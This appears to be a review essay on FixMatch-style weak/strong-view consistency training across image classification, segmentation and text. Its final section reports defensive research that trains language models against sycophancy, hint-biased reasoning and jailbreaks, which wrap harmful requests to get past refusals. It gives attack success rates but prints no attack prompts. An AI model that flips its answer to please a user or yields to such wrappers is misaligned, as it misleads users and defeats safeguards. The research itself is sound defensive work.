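*Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains for FixMatch on more familiar datasets, using a frozen pretrained network with LoRA. The table's second column repeats Li and colleagues' FixMatch results for a different network, trained from random weights.

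| CIFAR-100 labels | FixMatch from random weights | Pretrained, labels only | Pretrained, FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55.16% | 64.36% | 77.31% |
| 2,500 | 71.36% | 80.44% | 84.23% |
| 10,000 | 77.25% | 84.62% | 86.35% |

A pretrained network trained with a few labels beats the original FixMatch by seven to nine points, without using any unlabelled photographs from the task. Adding FixMatch improves the pretrained network by 13 points with 400 labels, but by fewer than two with 10,000. When Li and colleagues started from random weights, FixMatch improved the network by about 44 points with 400 labels.

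The strong view seems to matter for the remaining gain. With 400 labels, plain pseudo-labelling, which normally has no strongly augmented view, reached only 66.35%. On Food-101, photographs of 101 dishes, training on two labels per class alone reached 61.64%, while adding unlabelled images reached 58.43% with plain pseudo-labelling and 75.13% with FixMatch. These results are good evidence for training on two different views, but they don't show whether it works because of hidden features.

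The two studies used very different tasks. Zhang and colleagues picked ones on which frozen networks do badly. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's frozen features reached 78% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on Food-101, but between 33% and 69% on their six tasks. FixMatch therefore helped most consistently where the pretrained features already suited the classes. If it helped mainly by teaching missing features, we might expect the opposite.

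The theory can explain this, because Phase II requires mostly correct pseudo-labels, which a network with 35% accuracy can't provide. But in the setting with more labels, DINOv2 with LoRA reached 71.7% on the distance task from labels alone, while FixMatch reached only 42.9%. High initial accuracy is therefore not always enough, perhaps because shifting or hiding a vehicle can change the correct distance.

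### What a single pretrained network misses

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to use the unlabelled images that doesn't depend on strong augmentation. Their method, V-PET, works as follows.

1. Fine-tune several pretrained networks on the labelled images, using different add-ons.
2. Let each one choose a class for every unlabelled image.
3. Average these choices, so that three votes for "forest" and one for "park" become 0.75 and 0.25.
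4. Train a fresh copy of one network on the averaged labels, with no confidence threshold and only weak augmentation.

CLIP with LoRA averaged 54.7% accuracy when the pseudo-labels came from one fine-tuned network, 59.3% when they came from CLIP with both add-ons, and 60.5% when DINOv2 also contributed. For DINOv2 with LoRA, the corresponding figures were 52.9%, 56.7% and 61.2%.

This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's distillation, in which one network learns features that others have learned. It suggests that individual pretrained networks lack something useful that FixMatch often fails to supply. What they lack may not be a feature, though, because averaging also corrects mistakes that only one of the networks makes.

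Pretrained networks can favour some classes and so produce unbalanced pseudo-labels, as Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-Assisted Debiasing and Smoothing for Foundation Model-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Food-101 with two labels per class, DebiasPL, a method that corrects for this bias, reached 86.73%, almost 12 points above FixMatch. The feature-removal theory explains little about this imbalance, because in its model the network learns all classes at about the same rate.

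### Where FixMatch stands now

FixMatch is no longer the best choice in any of the comparisons above, but newer methods still use its weak and strong views. Liu and colleagues' method, TriNoL, has three LoRA add-ons and uses the confidence on the weak view to decide which one each image trains. When confidence is above 0.7, the first learns to predict the pseudo-label from the strong view. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the second learns to match the full list of probabilities. Below 0.3, the third learns to give the predicted class a lower probability.

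TriNoL reached 88.42% on Food-101 with two labels per class, compared with 87.73% for a single add-on of the same total size. At test time TriNoL uses only the first add-on, so the other two can help only through the final layer that all three share. The improvement is modest. On CIFAR-100, one other method did slightly better than TriNoL with 2,500 labels, and two did with 10,000.

Semi-supervised methods now have to beat fine-tuning on the labelled data alone. FixMatch can still do so when labels are scarce and the pretrained network already recognises the classes fairly well, but on unusual tasks it may make a good network worse.

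### One pseudo-label per pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, for instance to outline clouds in a satellite image. Let ŷᵢ be the most probable class at pixel i in the weak view, and pᵢˢ the class probabilities at the same pixel in the strong view. Averaged over N pixels, the FixMatch loss becomes

L = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ · H(ŷᵢ, pᵢˢ)

where mᵢ is 1 if the weak-view prediction at that pixel passes the confidence threshold and 0 otherwise. Training can thus use the middle of a cloud and ignore its uncertain edge. If the strong view flips or shifts the picture, the map of pseudo-labels has to move with it.

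In segmentation, hiding part of the image has two effects. If a square covers a car's wheel, the pixels under the square keep the pseudo-label "car", and the network can only predict their class from the surrounding pixels. The door is still visible, but a network that used the wheel to recognise it as part of a car must learn another feature, such as the handle. This second effect is close to the mechanism in the theory.

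CutMix avoids the guessing by pasting in part of another image together with that part's pseudo-labels, so every label still describes something visible. *CloudMatch* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with patches from other satellite scenes and from a second altered copy of the same scene. Puzzlingly, its loss as printed applies a threshold to the strong view's own prediction, which would discard the pixels where a hidden feature matters most. This may only be a notation error.

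Segmentation also casts doubt on the simplest rival explanation, the cluster assumption, which says that sparse regions separate the classes. *Semi-supervised semantic segmentation needs strong, varied perturbations* found no such regions in segmentation data, because two neighbouring pixels have almost the same surroundings even when the edge of an object runs between them. Versions of CutOut and CutMix still worked well, so their benefit can't depend on an existing gap between classes.

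Recent segmentation results for FixMatch are as mixed as those in classification. *μMatch* (2026) tested semi-supervised methods with pretrained networks on electron microscope images. FixMatch was worse than supervised training in every case. UniMatch v2, a later method that also uses weak and strong views, raised the score for outlining cell nuclei from 0.375 to 0.574, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean Teacher was best for mitochondria.

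With satellite images, *S5* (2025) found that the differences between FixMatch and two newer methods shrank when the unlabelled dataset was very large, and used FixMatch because it needed the least compute. But a network trained from random weights did poorly, which the paper attributes to wrong pseudo-labels. Here too, training on pseudo-labels seems to depend on pretraining rather than replace it.

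Some researchers now use other models to help produce the pseudo-labels. *Learning to Label* (2026) trains a network to outline the one object that a written description refers to. A language model that also accepts images locates the object, and SAM2, a general segmentation model, outlines it. The method combines this outline with the network's weak-view prediction to form the pseudo-label, then trains the network on the strong view. The confidence of the outside models often differs from that of the network. For "trucker hat", the outside models had a confidence of 0.95 and the network 0.25, while for "real cat" the figures were 0.39 and 0.98.

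Written descriptions also limit which augmentations are safe. Distorting an image's colours can make "the red car" wrong, and flipping the image can make "the man on the left" wrong.

### When the strong view is too easy

Wu and Cui's *Image-Feature Weak-to-Strong Consistency* (2024) starts from a problem that another group noticed in 2023. Many images remain easy to classify after strong augmentation, so their loss is close to zero and the network learns almost nothing from them. The paper is mainly about classification, but it borrows an idea from UniMatch, a segmentation method.

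The feature-removal theory could explain these easy images in two ways. The network may already have learned several features of the class, as it should by the end of training, so removing one makes no difference. Or it may still depend on one feature that the strong augmentation keeps failing to remove, in which case it has more to learn.

To make the task harder, Wu and Cui also alter the network's internal representation of the image. They shift, shear or smooth it, or set some of its channels or positions to zero. They make two altered copies of each unlabelled image. One combines a weak change to the image with a strong change to the internal representation. The other has a strong change to the image, plus a weak internal change if the image was easy for the network the last time it was processed.

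| Changes used in training | CIFAR-10, 40 labels | CIFAR-100, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Strong image changes only (FixMatch) | 92.53% | 53.58% |
| Strong image and internal changes in one copy | 88.26% | 51.47% |
| The same changes in separate copies | 95.53% | 64.54% |
| Full method | 95.82% | 66.26% |

The gain of almost 13 points on CIFAR-100 shows that FixMatch had left a lot unlearned, but not that the missing part was a set of hidden features. Leaving out any one type of internal change lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by about half a point, and dropping channels mattered barely more than shifting the representation, even though shifting removes much less. The full method also trains on two altered copies of each image instead of one, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

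UniMatch v2 is closer to the theory. It splits the network's channels into two complementary halves and uses one half for each of two strongly augmented views of an image. The predictions from both views are trained to match the same pseudo-labels, which should discourage the network from relying on a few channels. Token-Aware FixMatch also works inside the network, but it weakens the parts that contributed most to the prediction.

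### Rewriting a film review

Xie and colleagues could not blank out a square when they applied UDA to text, so they used other alterations, including back-translation. This method translates a sentence into another language, such as French, and then back into English, with some randomness in the choice of words. "The plot is dull and I nearly walked out" might come back as "The story is boring and I almost left."

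This removes the word "dull" but also supplies a replacement. A network that has learned only "dull" can label the original review as negative and then learn that "boring" also indicates a negative review. That is closer to Shen and colleagues' account, in which augmentation turns one feature into another, than to hiding a wheel. The example also fits label spreading, because translation can make two differently worded reviews more alike. Feature removal would apply if the translation dropped "dull" without replacing it and left only "I almost left".

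Their second method replaces individual words according to a score called TF-IDF. In its usual form, the score for a word is

(number of times it appears in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts that contain it)

Common words such as "the" score low, while "goalkeeper" scores high in an article about football. Xie and colleagues replace mostly low-scoring words and keep the high-scoring ones, because those reveal the topic. SA-CutOut does the opposite and hides whatever the network relies on most.

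Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA) presents word replacement as a method for topic classification and gives DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, as an example. With 140 labels and random starting weights, UDA cut the error on DBpedia from 41.14% to 7.24%. If word replacement was responsible, the gain can't have come from removing the strongest features. The network may have learned to ignore irrelevant words, which is closer to Oh and Yun's theory that CutOut helps by hiding noise.

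Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining, using BERT, a pretrained language network. On film reviews from IMDb with 20 labels, the errors were:

| Starting network | Labels only | UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| BERT, base size | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT, large | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| BERT, large, further pretrained on unlabelled reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

UDA helped in every row, but the gain shrank from 18 points to 2.3 as pretraining improved. It reduced error by the largest proportion, about 70%, with the smaller BERT. A network must be able to distinguish the classes to some extent before pseudo-labels can help it, and it has little to gain once it distinguishes them well. The last row also suggests that pretraining on the unlabelled reviews provides some of the same benefit as UDA.

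Much larger language models can now label such texts without any training on the task. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Noisy Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (Chung and Chen, 2025) adds these labels to ordinary semi-supervised training. Because the labels may be wrong, a separate output layer learns to predict them, while the main output layer learns from true labels and the network's own pseudo-labels. Both layers share the rest of the network. Across eight datasets of images, text and sound, this method reduced error by up to 56% compared with ordinary semi-supervised methods.

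### Adding a misleading hint

Consistency training of language models resembles FixMatch, but the altered input has information added instead of removed. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but switches to B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) train the model to give the same reasoning and answer with the hint as it gave without it. The plain question acts as the weak view and supplies the target for the strong view, the question with the hint, so training doesn't require correct answers.

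Training GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, on one kind of misleading hint reduced its rate of biased reasoning by 86% on tasks that weren't part of the training. It also reduced the effect of other kinds of bias by 37% on average, so the model learned more than to ignore one phrase.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around a model's refusal. They trained the model on the wrapped request, using its response to the bare request as the target. On one test set, the share of attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. They also tried training the model's internal activations to match on the two prompts, which worked equally well against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but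 less well against jailbreaks.

Suppose the correct answer scores 2 higher than B on the plain question, and the hint adds 3 to B's score. If these are the only two answers, the probability of the correct one is 0.88 without the hint and 0.27 with it. Training on the prompt with the hint pushes the correct answer's score up by 0.73 and B's score down by the same amount. Unlike the part of an image that CutOut removes, the hint is visible, so part of this push directly weakens the model's response to it.

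When CutOut hides a wheel, the theory's small network keeps its response to wheels and also learns to detect headlights. Consistency training instead teaches a language model to stop using a feature, and the model can still see the whole original question. The success of this training is good evidence that a model's own output can be a useful target, but it doesn't test whether hiding a useful feature makes a network learn another.

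Consistency training also removes only the influences that someone thought to add, or similar ones. If the model already relies on something misleading in the plain question, such as the length of the answer options, the target contains the resulting mistake and training reinforces it.
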